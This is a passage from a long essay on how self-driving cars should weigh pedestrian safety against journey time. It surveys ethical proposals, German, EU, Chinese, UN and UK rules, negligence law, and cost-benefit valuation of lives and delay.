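In 2014, the philosopher Jason Millar argued for letting the owner decide, using a thought experiment he called the Tunnel Problem. A car carrying one person approaches a narrow mountain tunnel, and a child trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can hit the child or swerve into the rock and kill its passenger. Millar compared an engineer who settles this in advance to a doctor who makes a grave decision on a patient's behalf. Medicine replaced that kind of paternalism with informed consent, and he thought engineering should do the same. In a small reader poll, 44% of respondents wanted the passenger to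 decide, 33% lawmakers, and 12% the manufacturer.

Millar's comparison only partly fits, because a patient who refuses an operation risks only his own life, while a passenger who has told the car to keep going has also decided what happens to the child.

In 2017, Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor, legal scholars in Italy, proposed giving passengers an "ethical knob". It runs from altruistic through impartial to egoistic and sets how much the passenger's life counts against the lives of others. Suppose swerving has a 30% chance of killing the passenger and driving on has a 50% chance of killing a pedestrian. At the impartial setting, the two lives count equally, so the car compares 30 with 50 and swerves. If the passenger's life counts twice as much, the 30 becomes 60, which is more than 50, so the car drives on.

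Their reason was partly legal. Many legal systems excuse a person who harms someone else to save his own life in an emergency. An engineer who programs the same outcome months earlier, while in no danger, may have no such excuse. The knob returns the choice to the person whose life is at stake, although that person also makes it in advance.

Tesla has already sold something like a knob for everyday caution. In 2021 it let drivers testing its Full Self-Driving software, which a human has to supervise, choose a profile such as "Chill" or "Assertive". The assertive profile kept a shorter following distance and changed lanes more often. The software could also roll slowly through stop signs when it detected nobody nearby. American regulators objected, and in early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to remove the rolling stops but kept the other differences between the profiles. In effect,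 the public set a minimum level of caution and owners chose above it, which is probably the most defensible role for a knob. Society would still have to decide where the minimum should be, and a driverless taxi has no owner on board to choose a profile.

In practice, the manufacturer makes most of these decisions today. There is some case for this, since it understands the system, can correct mistakes with an update, and may have to pay for injuries the car causes. But its customers are passengers, which gives it a reason to favor them over other people on the road. In 2016 a Mercedes safety manager told a car magazine that the company's self-driving cars would save the people inside, and Mercedes disowned the remark after a public outcry. Liability only partly offsets this bias. It gives a company a reason to prevent injuries that a court would blame on it, but people stuck behind a timid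 car can hardly sue over the delay, and a pedestrian who was frightened but unhurt will seldom sue.

*The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) argues that the public sector, rather than companies, should decide what a car does in an unavoidable crash. Co-author Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist, gave an interview for the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* under the heading "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

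Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that every car should have the same mandatory setting. If owners could choose, they reasoned, even people who wanted a considerate car would choose a selfish one for fear that others would exploit them. A mandatory setting that minimised total harm would leave everybody safer. The argument does not rely on shared morals, because everyone is sometimes in a car and sometimes in front of one, and so has a selfish reason to accept the rule before knowing who will be in the next crash.

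That reasoning depends on people being both passengers and pedestrians. A commuter who takes robotaxis and also walks gains as a pedestrian what she gives up as a passenger. Someone who never rides in a car gets only the risk from a less cautious setting, so the rule that suits the commuter may not suit him. Self-interest alone won't get everyone to agree on a level of caution, although it may well lead to agreement that there should be one.

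Luo and Mei, two philosophers at Guizhou University in China, also want a mandatory setting. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Function Without High-Order Moral Algorithms?*, they argue that the government should set one industry standard, and that wide and thorough discussion can resolve the disputes about what it should contain. That seems too hopeful. The Deliberative Polls showed that discussion can help people agree on what a choice is about, but people who agree on that can still disagree about the answer.

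### Authority under disagreement

Himmelreich thinks it is a mistake to start by looking for the correct moral theory to program into a car. In *Ethics of Technology Needs More Political Philosophy*, a 2020 article in *Communications of the ACM*, he urged engineers and ethicists to pay attention to pluralism, individual agency and legitimate authority. Moral philosophers ask what the right thing to do is, and political philosophers ask how people who keep disagreeing about the answer can live under common rules.

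Whether a rule is legitimate is a separate question from whether it is correct. Suppose a philosopher proved that a car should slow down whenever the chance of someone stepping into the road exceeds one in a thousand. Some residents would still reject the proof, and could do so reasonably and in good faith. If a company then put the setting into every car in town, they would have a complaint even if the philosopher was right, because the company had no authority over them. The same residents may pay a tax they consider too high, because a legislature they can vote out had the authority to set it.

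This answers part of van Praat's pessimism about a framework. Van Praat treated conflicting values as the obstacle, but Himmelreich sees them as the reason to settle the matter politically, because people who already agreed would not need politics.

A majority can still treat a minority badly. If most voters drive, they might vote to put nearly all of the risk on cyclists. Children are among the pedestrians a car is most likely to misjudge, and they cannot vote. A legitimate framework therefore has to include some protections that a majority cannot remove.

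It isn't obvious which society should vote, either. In August 2023 California's utilities commission voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected, and the fire chief complained that the cars were getting in the way of emergency crews. Both the state and the city were legitimate governments, but the state had the legal power to decide even though the people of San Francisco lived with the consequences.

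### What Germany wrote down

Germany was the first country to seriously attempt a framework. In 2016 its transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a group of fourteen people chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. The members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of the German automobile club and the federation of consumer organisations. None came from a pedestrians' or cyclists' association. After five plenary meetings, the commission issued 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017).

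Under the second rule, the state may license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, which the commission called "a positive balance of risks". The fifth rule, which comes closest to addressing the crossing, requires cars to drive defensively and anticipate hazards, "posing as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users". The commission must have meant as little risk as possible while still completing the trip, but it didn't say how quickly the car should do so.

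In the discussion accompanying the rules, the commission wrote, "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom." It added that people must weigh safety risks against restrictions on freedom through a process based on democracy and fundamental rights. The commission was addressing a narrower question, whether the state could stop people from driving when a computer would drive more safely, and it defended a person's freedom to make unreasonable choices. A passenger's wish to arrive sooner is a weaker kind of freedom, and the risk falls largely on others. Still, the commission assigned the weighing to democratic politics and did not claim to have done it itself.

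The commission prohibited any choice of victim by age, sex or other personal features in an unavoidable crash, and it refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several. It thought general programming to reduce the number of casualties might still be justifiable if it lowered the risk to every road user equally. It compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand but is in everyone's interest when it begins. The commission reported that it had not fully agreed on cases where several people are already in danger and a car can save only some of them.

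The vaccination argument can be extended to everyday caution, although the commission didn't do so. The result then depends on what the car is compared with. A brisk self-driving car fails the test when compared with a gentle one, because it saves passengers time by putting pedestrians at greater risk. It may pass when compared with a human driver, because it may be safer for everybody.

In 2021 Germany put some of this into law. A committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, recommended the bill with the votes of the two governing parties and the liberal FDP. The new section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires a self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the car cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must give the protection of human life "the highest priority", in the translation by Kriebitz and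 colleagues. If the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system may not weigh people's personal characteristics. A 2022 ordinance added that the car may not prioritize protecting its occupants over other people, which ruled out what the Mercedes manager had described.

Kriebitz and colleagues point out that the act does not define "personal characteristic", so it is unclear whether the term covers jaywalking, for example. They also want a clear statement on whether the number of people at risk may count. The gap is larger for ordinary driving, because the priority for human life applies only once harm has become unavoidable. While the woman stands on the pavement, harm can still be avoided, so the clause does not determine whether the car should stop. The general duty to avoid and reduce harm does apply to her, but it does not specify how much delay is justified. Manufacturers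 and the authority that approves their cars have to work that out.

### The European and Chinese guidance

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by the European Commission's expert group, makes 20 recommendations. The first is that self-driving cars must not increase physical harm compared with a benchmark based on conventional driving, and that no category of road user may be at greater risk than under that benchmark. Other benefits, including less congestion, cannot compensate for an increase in harm. The requirement applies separately to each new model or software update, so a company cannot offset a dangerous one with safer ones.

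This requirement limits companies but still leaves them a wide range of choices. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 people over a certain distance. A self-driving fleet would injure 30 over the same distance on a gentle setting and 60 on a brisk one. Both settings meet the requirement as long as no group of people is worse off than before. The company could choose the brisk setting and accept 30 more injuries in exchange for shorter trips. The group also wanted companies to keep improving safety, but it didn't say how quickly, or at what point more delay would stop being worthwhile.

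Its fourth recommendation is more definite. The expert group accepts that a car may sometimes have to break a traffic rule for safety, for instance by mounting a kerb to let an ambulance through, but holds that comfort and efficiency never justify doing so. If that became law, a car could cross a solid line to get round a parked delivery truck, as Waymo's cars now do, only if it had a safety reason or the traffic rules were changed. Otherwise it would have to wait.

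The fifth recommendation concerns who should benefit from the caution. If cyclists account for 5% of the time people spend on the road but 15% of the deaths, they bear three times their share. The experts would then let governments require cars to slow down near cyclists and leave them more room, even if other road users got less, provided that the total harm to those others did not rise. The experts came close to telling passengers to give up time for a particular group, but did not say how much.

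Their underlying principles also conflict. Dignity forbids sacrificing a person's life for other social goods, while autonomy protects people from "unreasonable restrictions of their capacity to move". The experts acknowledged that such tensions would arise and called for the wider public to help resolve them through inclusive deliberation. Like the German commission, they left the hardest part of the question to a political process that had not yet taken place.

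China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued an ethics guideline on 23 July 2025. Wang (2025), in *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*, reports that it puts the safety of life first and calls for minimizing harm to humans in unavoidable accidents. It also assigns responsibility by level of automation. Human drivers are responsible for cars up to level 2, responsibility at levels 3 and 4 depends on the situation, and at level 5 the system itself is generally the "primary responsible entity". However, a car cannot pay damages or go to prison, so some person or company will have to answer for the harm it causes.

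Li (2025) reports in *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving* that the priority for life covers people inside and outside the car. Zhang and Woo of Reuters described it as a duty to put user safety first, which would treat pedestrians very differently. Li also reports that those responsible must keep risks at a "reasonable and manageable level". This standard allows some risk, as any workable rule must, but neither Wang nor Li mentions guidance on how much risk a faster trip could justify.

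The three sets of guidance agree that life comes before property and that cars should reduce harm, but none contains anything an engineer could use to choose a speed for the crossing. One explanation is that ethics commissions are the wrong bodies to choose it. They lack the mandate from voters that legislatures have, and choosing a number would have exposed their disagreements. Legislatures regularly choose such numbers for human drivers.

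### A speed limit in Wales

In July 2022 the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, voted by 39 to 15 to lower the default speed limit on most streets in built-up areas from 30 to 20 mph. The change took effect on 17 September 2023. The government argued that slower traffic would save lives and make walking and cycling more attractive, and it expected a typical trip to take about a minute longer. It estimated that the change would cost the economy around £4.5 billion over 30 years, mainly because of longer journeys. The Senedd approved it despite this estimate, openly accepting longer journeys in exchange for safety.

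Average speeds on monitored roads fell by roughly 2 to 4 mph, though not to 20 mph. In the first year, about 100 fewer people were killed or seriously injured on 20 and 30 mph roads than in the year before, and casualties of all kinds fell by about a quarter. Officials count the two types of road together because so many roads changed from one limit to the other. Some of the fall may have had other causes, since casualty figures vary from year to year and a before-and-after comparison can't separate those causes from the effect of the limit. But the limit very likely contributed, because lower speeds shorten stopping distances and weaken impacts.

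Nearly 470,000 people signed a petition to reverse the change, in a country of about 3.1 million, and vandals defaced road signs. In 2024 a new transport secretary, Ken Skates, conceded that the government had not got everything right. That July the government issued new guidance that made it easier for councils to return suitable roads to 30 mph, but the default limit remained at 20.

The Welsh case suggests that a society can settle such a question while its members disagree. The Welsh disagreed bitterly, but the Senedd still produced a rule that drivers could follow and officials could enforce. The government revised the rule when it proved too blunt in places. Nobody had to decide exactly how many minutes a life is worth, and the people who lost the vote could still press for changes.

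A speed limit is an unusually easy case, however, because it is a single number posted on a sign and every driver feels its effect. A self-driving car's following distance, or the confidence it needs before it brakes, is invisible to almost everyone, and voters cannot object to a choice they don't know anyone has made. To address this, the German commission's twelfth rule calls for the guidance on programming self-driving cars to be as transparent as possible, and for a suitable independent body to review it.

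## The view that the standard of a good human driver is enough

A speed limit covers only a small part of driving. Decisions such as how much room to leave, or how to pass someone standing at the kerb, fall under a general duty to take reasonable care, which courts have applied to motorists for over a century. Some engineers and lawyers conclude that society has already written its framework and only needs to hold self-driving cars to it. Chris Gerdes, a mechanical engineer at Stanford University and a former chief innovation officer of the US Department of Transportation, argued in a 2023 talk, *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, that the duties society places on human drivers already answer the question "How Safe is Safe Enough?"

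If Gerdes is right, van Praat's two obstacles matter much less. People who disagree about freedom and safety already drive under the same body of law, and a duty to be reasonable applies even in situations that legislators didn't foresee.

### What drivers already owe other people

*Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on turning traffic rules into computer logic, sets out four things that someone suing a driver for negligence usually has to prove: the claimant suffered harm, the driver owed the claimant a duty of care, the driver broke that duty, and the carelessness caused the harm. The parties rarely dispute the duty itself, because the common law has long accepted that drivers owe it to other road users (Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan, *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars*, 2019). Much of the argument is therefore about whether the driver was careful enough.

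Courts hold drivers to the standard of a reasonable driver, whatever their own abilities. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner to the standard of a competent driver even though she had done her best. By the same reasoning, a company could not excuse its software's mistakes by saying that the software was new to driving.

The duty favours pedestrians. *Mind the Gaps* calls it asymmetrical and says that a driver should proceed defensively and anticipate what others might do. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model text that American states adapt, similarly requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian, whatever its other rules permit. It also requires them to choose a "reasonable and prudent" speed and following distance.

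*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) bases a method for self-driving cars on this law. Gerdes wrote it with collaborators at the carmaker Ford. They regard traffic law and related court decisions as a social contract, which legislators and judges have refined until it reflects "the balance between safety and mobility that society demands".

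That claim is open to doubt, because legislators set speed limits knowing that many people will exceed them and that the police will tolerate some speeding. In practice, the balance between safety and usability therefore depends on drivers' habits as well as the written law, and a car that obeyed every rule would be slower than the traffic around it. D'Amato and colleagues accept that strict compliance may reduce mobility. They want developers who think a rule slows traffic without making anyone safer to raise this with regulators, so that the public can see the argument.

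### Suing a computer driver

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, would apply the ordinary law of negligence to self-driving software. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they ask legislatures to create a legal category called the "computer driver", so that anyone hurt by its negligent driving could sue the manufacturer. Under product liability, the alternative, the claimant generally has to show that the product was defective. For a trained model, that could mean hiring experts to examine the software after an ordinary collision. In a negligence case, the court would only have to decide whether a reasonable driver would have driven that way.

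This proposal needs a new statute, so D'Amato and colleagues go too far when they write that their approach requires "no need for new laws". But the statute would only establish who is responsible for the driving, without changing the standard of driving.

The standard is also stricter than matching the average driver. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) specifies a "reasonable driver" rather than an "average driver". The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and a court would find many of them negligent.

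Negligence law also applies to each crash separately. Suppose a fleet halves the number of road deaths, but one of its cars runs a red light and kills someone in a crosswalk. The fleet would still easily pass the German commission's test of a positive balance of risks. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that a person who has saved a thousand lives does not get "a coupon for one free homicide", and that a computer driver shouldn't either. On this view, a good average safety record does not excuse a company whose cars sometimes drive carelessly to save passengers time.

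Koopman and Widen use a case based on a real robotaxi crash to show how the law would settle a trade between safety and usability without a formula. A robotaxi was turning left across a wide road at night as another car approached, speeding, in a turn-only lane. The software calculated that the other car would have to slow down and turn, leaving the robotaxi enough time to go first. Instead, the other car went straight. The robotaxi stopped in its path, and the collision caused several injuries. The company blamed the speeding driver, but Koopman and Widen think the robotaxi should have let the car pass, which would probably have taken only a few seconds on a quiet road.

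They would require a computer driver to expect other people to break the rules in readily foreseeable ways, such as speeding or rolling through a stop sign. This helps with van Praat's junction on the 80 km/h road. A driver turning there has to allow for someone doing 100, and perhaps 120, but doesn't have to wait in case a car is doing 250. The duty of care covers only foreseeable dangers, so the car doesn't have to wait at the junction forever.

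Negligence law offers much less guidance on cars that are too cautious, because people who are only delayed can hardly sue. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that is rear-ended twice as often as human drivers, although the driver behind is blamed every time. They would count those crashes against the fleet, because sudden, puzzling braking helps cause them.

### Crossing the double line

Drivers sometimes have to choose between obeying a rule and avoiding a crash. American courts allow for this through the defence of necessity, which excuses someone for breaking the law when there was no other reasonable way to prevent a greater and imminent harm. Judges have also interpreted some rules as flexible. In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), the state's highest criminal court said that a driver may leave the lane to some degree, if prudent, to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from the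 bike lane.

D'Amato and colleagues turn this law into instructions for a car. The car may break a traffic rule only if a collision is imminent, it cannot avoid the collision lawfully, obeying the rule would do more harm, and breaking it would not violate its duty to anyone else. Suppose a pedestrian steps out on a two-lane road with a double yellow line, too close for the car to stop. If the opposite lane is empty, the car should cross the line. If somebody is coming the other way, it should stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can, even if it will still hit the pedestrian, because swerving would endanger a person who had no part in the conflict.

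With a parked delivery van, no collision is imminent, so necessity does not excuse crossing the line, and the only reason to cross is to save time. D'Amato and colleagues still allow crossing where the law's wording can be read to permit it. Some codes let drivers enter the opposite side of the road to avoid a "hazard or obstruction", and a developer may count a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction. Where a rule calls for judgment, D'Amato and colleagues want the car to choose manoeuvres that keep it or other people moving, as long as the risk is not unreasonable.

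Where a rule is explicit, they want the car to obey it. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes applies this to speeding. Some developers want cars to speed when nearby human drivers do, and he replies that the law gives no basis for it.

The European expert group held that efficiency never justifies breaking a traffic rule. D'Amato and colleagues agree about explicit rules, but they would describe passing the van as interpreting a rule rather than breaking it. Whether Waymo's cars may cross a double yellow line to pass a delivery truck would then depend on the wording of each state's code.

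The paper also proposes a scheme for everyday driving in which the software surrounds the car with three zones whose sizes change with speed, weather and who is nearby. The outermost is for comfort, and if somebody enters it, the car may have to brake or steer harder than passengers like. Inside it is the duty-of-care zone, which marks the smallest distance that still counts as reasonable care. Entry into the innermost zone counts as a collision. The car normally keeps other people out of both outer zones, but if it can't, it gives up the comfort zone first.

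This approach gives safety priority over usability instead of adding the two into one score. No gain in comfort or time can justify planning to enter someone's duty-of-care zone. Outside that zone, the choice may depend on comfort, and a company can even tune the ride to suit its brand.

The size of the middle zone is then decisive. D'Amato and colleagues say that it should reflect the physics of the car, traffic law and what other people can reasonably expect. They don't make it large enough to guarantee no collisions, because the legal duty doesn't require that. They warn that an oversized zone would slow traffic and could rule out an evasive manoeuvre that would have worked. Within those limits, the developer chooses the distance.

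### The United Nations rules

Governments have been writing the same kind of standard into international rules. Countries from around the world agree on vehicle regulations at WP.29, a forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In June 2026 the forum backed two closely matched texts on automated driving, because its members belong to two treaties. A 1958 agreement serves countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. A 1998 agreement also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars.

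According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the parties to the 1998 agreement established its text, a Global Technical Regulation, on 24 June 2026. Twelve members voted for it, including China, the European Union, Britain and the United States, and three countries abstained. Each country now decides how much of it to adopt. The text under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is still a draft. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force in late January 2027.

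Both texts require an ADS to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They seldom set performance requirements for particular tests. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that they rely more on a safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring once the cars are on the road.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, explains safety management systems and safety cases. A safety management system is how a company organises itself to handle risk, from a car's design until it leaves service, and auditors check it periodically. A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. For a pedestrian crossing, a manufacturer might claim that its car poses no unreasonable risk to people standing at the kerb. It might argue that the car slows down enough to stop for almost anyone who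 steps out, and support this with simulations, track tests and records of real trips. After launch, the company has to investigate safety-related events, report them to the authorities and revise its analysis based on what it learns.

The manufacturer therefore still proposes how much safety to trade for usability, but it has to defend that choice to officials, which Uber never had to do for its one-second pause. Voters may never read a safety case, though, so this requirement only partly answers the complaint that companies make such choices in private.

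The Global Technical Regulation requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Applying this requirement can depend on a standard of careful driving, even though its wording seems to put safety above everything else. If a child runs out from behind a parked car, for example, people will disagree about whether the driving caused the collision, and the natural way to decide is to consider how a careful driver would have approached the spot.

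A car could also break the rules by being too cautious, because paragraph 6.1.2.3 of the draft regulation concerns unreasonable disruption of traffic. In April 2026 Britain proposed a clarification, which UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises. It confirms that a car may make other people adjust their speed in normal interactions, such as when it joins a main road, slows for a traffic light or waits to turn across oncoming traffic. Stopping for a woman who may not want to cross is a harder case, and the Global Technical Regulation gives no limit in seconds because, as Sidley notes, it sets no quantitative performance requirements.

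Draft guidance leaves the meaning of "competent and careful" largely to manufacturers. Under UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, taking national differences into account. They may compare the car with a model of a reference driver, check it against a list of good driving behaviours, or combine methods, and the guidance does not presume that any approach is better than another. Two companies could therefore choose different settings for the same crossing and both comply. The drafters planned to submit a refined version in September 2026, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

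None of this automatically changes American law. In early 2026 the United States had no federal regulation specifically for automated driving, and the law firm Sidley thought it almost certain that the country would not copy the UN text. US law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which suits a crash test better than a safety case. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill to expand the federal road safety agency's authority over automated vehicles and replace the differing state rules with a clearer federal framework. Currently, the federal government regulates equipment and the states regulate driving, so a driver's duty at a crosswalk in San Francisco is mainly a matter of California law.

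### Britain's ten principles

Britain is trying to define the standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary can authorise a self-driving car only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. In judging this, the secretary must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. Its aims under the act are that self-driving cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads should be safer with them than without them. The secretary must also report every year on how the cars perform.

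The UK government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (17 June 2026) contains a draft statement with ten principles, most of which relate to the trade-off between safety and usability.

| Draft principle | Bearing on the trade-off |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow traffic law and the Highway Code | Caps speed and settles some questions of priority |
| 2. Keep control of the vehicle | Calls for smooth driving as well as safe driving |
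| 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards | Calls for timely action, with no threshold for acting |
| 4. Adapt to road and weather conditions | Calls for safe margins, with no distances |
| 5. Behave predictably | Counts against sudden or puzzling stops |
| 6. Improve road safety for all | Seeks to minimise risk and protects each group from a disproportionate increase |
| 7. Interact safely with all road users | Calls for consideration around those most at risk |
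| 8. Interact safely with emergency services | Little, beyond keeping out of their way |
| 9. Drive only within the design limits | Accepts less usability where the car cannot cope |
| 10. Take account of the territory | Bases comparisons on local drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding |

None of the ten principles assigns a weight to anything. If engineers took the sixth literally, the car would drive very slowly. The second and fifth limit this somewhat, because a car that keeps braking for no visible reason is neither smooth nor predictable. But the draft doesn't rank the principles, and none of them mentions journey times or the queue behind the car. The government also declined to set a numerical safety target.

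The act would have allowed a standard above that of a careful and competent driver. The UK government decided against this partly because nobody had defined a higher standard in a way officials could measure. It also expected that demanding more than the UN rules require would slow authorisation and delay the cars' safety benefits. This is a national trade-off between safety and usability, because a higher standard makes each car safer but leaves human drivers on the road for longer.

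That argument works only if the cars that pass are much safer than the drivers they replace. The government cites Waymo's finding that over 56.7 million miles in the United States, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. The government acknowledges that this figure comes from one company and that other companies' cars may do worse in Britain. The comparison is also with average drivers, so it doesn't show that the cars match careful and competent ones.

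The delay argument also applies more easily to the approval process than to driving style. Requiring cars to pass people at the kerb 5 km/h more slowly would take a software change and some testing, and might hardly delay the launch. Postponed benefits count against standards that are slow to meet or impossible to measure, but not against every added precaution.

### The woman at the crossing

The standard handles van Praat's example better than his essay suggests. Under the Highway Code, drivers at a British zebra crossing should give way to people waiting to cross and must give way once someone has stepped onto the crossing. The woman with the phone has not stepped onto it, and she may not be waiting to cross. A careful driver would slow down well before reaching her, watch for her to turn her head or step towards the kerb, and stop if she did either. If she stayed where she was, the driver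 would go past slowly. Stopping for a moment to let her decide would also be reasonable.

So the standard rules out both driving past her at 50 km/h as if she weren't there and waiting until she finishes her call. Most people would probably accept both conclusions without first agreeing on a theory of value.

However, this standard still allows several careful ways of driving. One driver might slow to 30 km/h and another to 20, and an examiner could pass both. Driving the last 30 metres at the lower speed takes a little under two seconds longer, but it cuts the stopping distance from about 9 metres to 5 for a car that starts braking within half a second. A company has to choose one speed for its whole fleet.

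An ADS that reacts faster than a human can drive faster and still stop in the same distance. Suppose that an attentive human takes 1.5 seconds to start braking, an ADS takes half a second, and their brakes are equally good. The human at 30 km/h and the ADS at 45 km/h would both need about 17.5 metres to stop. A company would be wrong to conclude that 45 km/h is just as safe, because if the woman stepped out 10 metres ahead, the human would hit her at 30 km/h, before starting to brake, and the ADS would hit her at about 37 km/h.

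Even at a speed that made the risk equal, somebody would have to decide who benefits from the faster reactions. If an ADS need only match the safety of a careful human, the company can use the whole advantage to shorten trips. But if it has to behave as a careful human would, it slows to 30 km/h and the pedestrian benefits instead. The British act refers to a level of safety, the draft principles describe behaviour, and the UN guidance permits either approach. The British government expects cars that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as those drivers. They would probably be safer, because they would react faster.

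### What the good driver would do

These choices lead to the main objection, that the standard doesn't specify what a good human driver does. Waymo researchers write in *Being Good at Driving* that people have wrestled with the definition of good driving for over a century, and that no existing framing brings their ideas together. In British government workshops, members of the public often found the phrase "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous.

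Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), a newsletter essay sympathetic to self-driving cars, argues that a company needs to know in advance what the standard requires, more than a human driver does. Two professional drivers may pass the same school quite differently without either being wrong. If one of them hits somebody, we reconstruct the scene and decide which risks the driver should have anticipated. If the standard for self-driving cars also becomes specific only after a crash, every crash can become proof that the car should have been more careful. Companies might respond by avoiding complicated streets, until their robotaxis ran only on wide, empty roads after midnight.

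The usual reply is that courts have always worked this way. Pilots and doctors also use their judgment, and others review it afterwards by standards their professions have developed over time. Driving can sometimes be judged without hindsight, too. When the Waymo car hit the child in Santa Monica, parents were dropping children off at school, cars were double-parked and a crossing guard was on duty. According to Changing Lanes, Koopman asks whether the car was already driving cautiously enough for those conditions before the child appeared. Waymo's defenders argued that a human would have hit the child harder. The car may have braked better than a human would have and still have approached too fast.

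Courts have occasionally tried to replace the standard with an exact rule. In 1927, in a case about a driver killed at a railway crossing, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes of the US Supreme Court wrote that drivers must stop and get out to look if they could not otherwise be sure whether a train was dangerously near. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that getting out could be useless or even dangerous, since a train might arrive while the driver was walking back to the car. The court limited the rule and left such cases largely to juries.

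That history supports the reply, but it also shows that courts can recognise carelessness without being able to say in advance exactly how much care is enough. Courts also learn slowly. D'Amato and colleagues note that very few traffic violations reach an appeal court, and that a state court's ruling holds only in that state. Judges also hear far more about too little caution than about too much. Rulings on self-driving cars could have a wider effect, though, because a judgment against one robotaxi can lead the company to update its whole fleet.

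The duty of care therefore works well as a minimum. It has legitimate origins, applies to events nobody planned for, and can be used to identify a car that drove carelessly. It is much less useful for choosing between two careful settings, one of which injures slightly more people but saves everybody else a little time.

Changing Lanes suggests making the minimum more exact where the signs of danger are obvious. Regulators would set firm requirements for places such as school zones during opening hours, construction sites, and the streets around a stadium before and after a match. Elsewhere, companies would have to disclose after a serious incident what the car had detected and how it had responded, and regulators would commit in advance not to treat every bad outcome as proof of fault. Once a regulator had chosen the speed for school zones, an engineer could program that requirement directly.

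## The view that the trade-off should be set in numbers

A regulator who sets a speed for school zones needs a reason to choose 25 km/h rather than 20. One method is to express injuries and delays in the same unit, add them up for each speed, and pick the speed with the lowest total. Governments have long assessed new roads this way. Some engineers would instead fix particular quantities, such as the gap between two cars, without putting a price on anything. Others want the car to calculate how each possible path would spread risk among the people nearby.

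An engineer could program any of these methods, unlike the German and European guidance. But somebody has to supply the inputs each one needs.

### Pricing delay and injury

Officials use the value of a statistical life to count deaths in money. This is the total that a large group of people would pay for a small reduction in risk that prevents, on average, one death among them. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 prices. The figure was $9.1 million in 2012, and the department raises it as prices and real incomes grow.

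The $14.2 million value applies to small risks spread over many people. It doesn't mean that anyone would agree to be killed for that sum, or that rescuers should abandon a trapped miner once the rescue has cost that much.

The department also puts a dollar value on delay, partly because safety rules sometimes slow travel, as it explains in its *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis*. In a presentation for grant applicants, *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), it values an hour at $21.80 per person and assumes 1.52 people in each car. One example is a railway crossing where closed gates delay 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each and seven people died in ten years. Separating the road from the track would save about $400,000 worth of time a year and prevent deaths valued at $9.6 million a year, more than twenty times as much.

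The same method can be applied to van Praat's woman with the phone. The car should stop if

*p* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of hitting her if the car drives on, *H* is the average cost of the harm if it does hit her, and *C* is the cost of the delay. Assume that stopping holds up the car and three cars behind it for six seconds each. At the official values, that delay costs about 22 cents. Assume also that a collision costs $1 million on average, which allows for one death in about twenty collisions as well as the injuries. The car should then stop if the chance of hitting her is greater than about one in 4.5 million.

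Van Praat's "solid chance" of an accident would make this an easy decision. If the chance were one in a hundred, the expected harm would be $10,000, while the delay would cost 22 cents. The decision is close only when the chance is tiny.

The inequality compares stopping with driving on, but the car can also slow down. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of hitting her is one in a million at 30 km/h, and that driving the last 30 metres at 20 km/h cuts the risk by 90%.

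| Action | Expected harm | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on at 30 km/h | $1.00 | none | $1.00 |
| Slow to 20 km/h | $0.10 | $0.07 | $0.17 |
| Stop | none | $0.22 | $0.22 |

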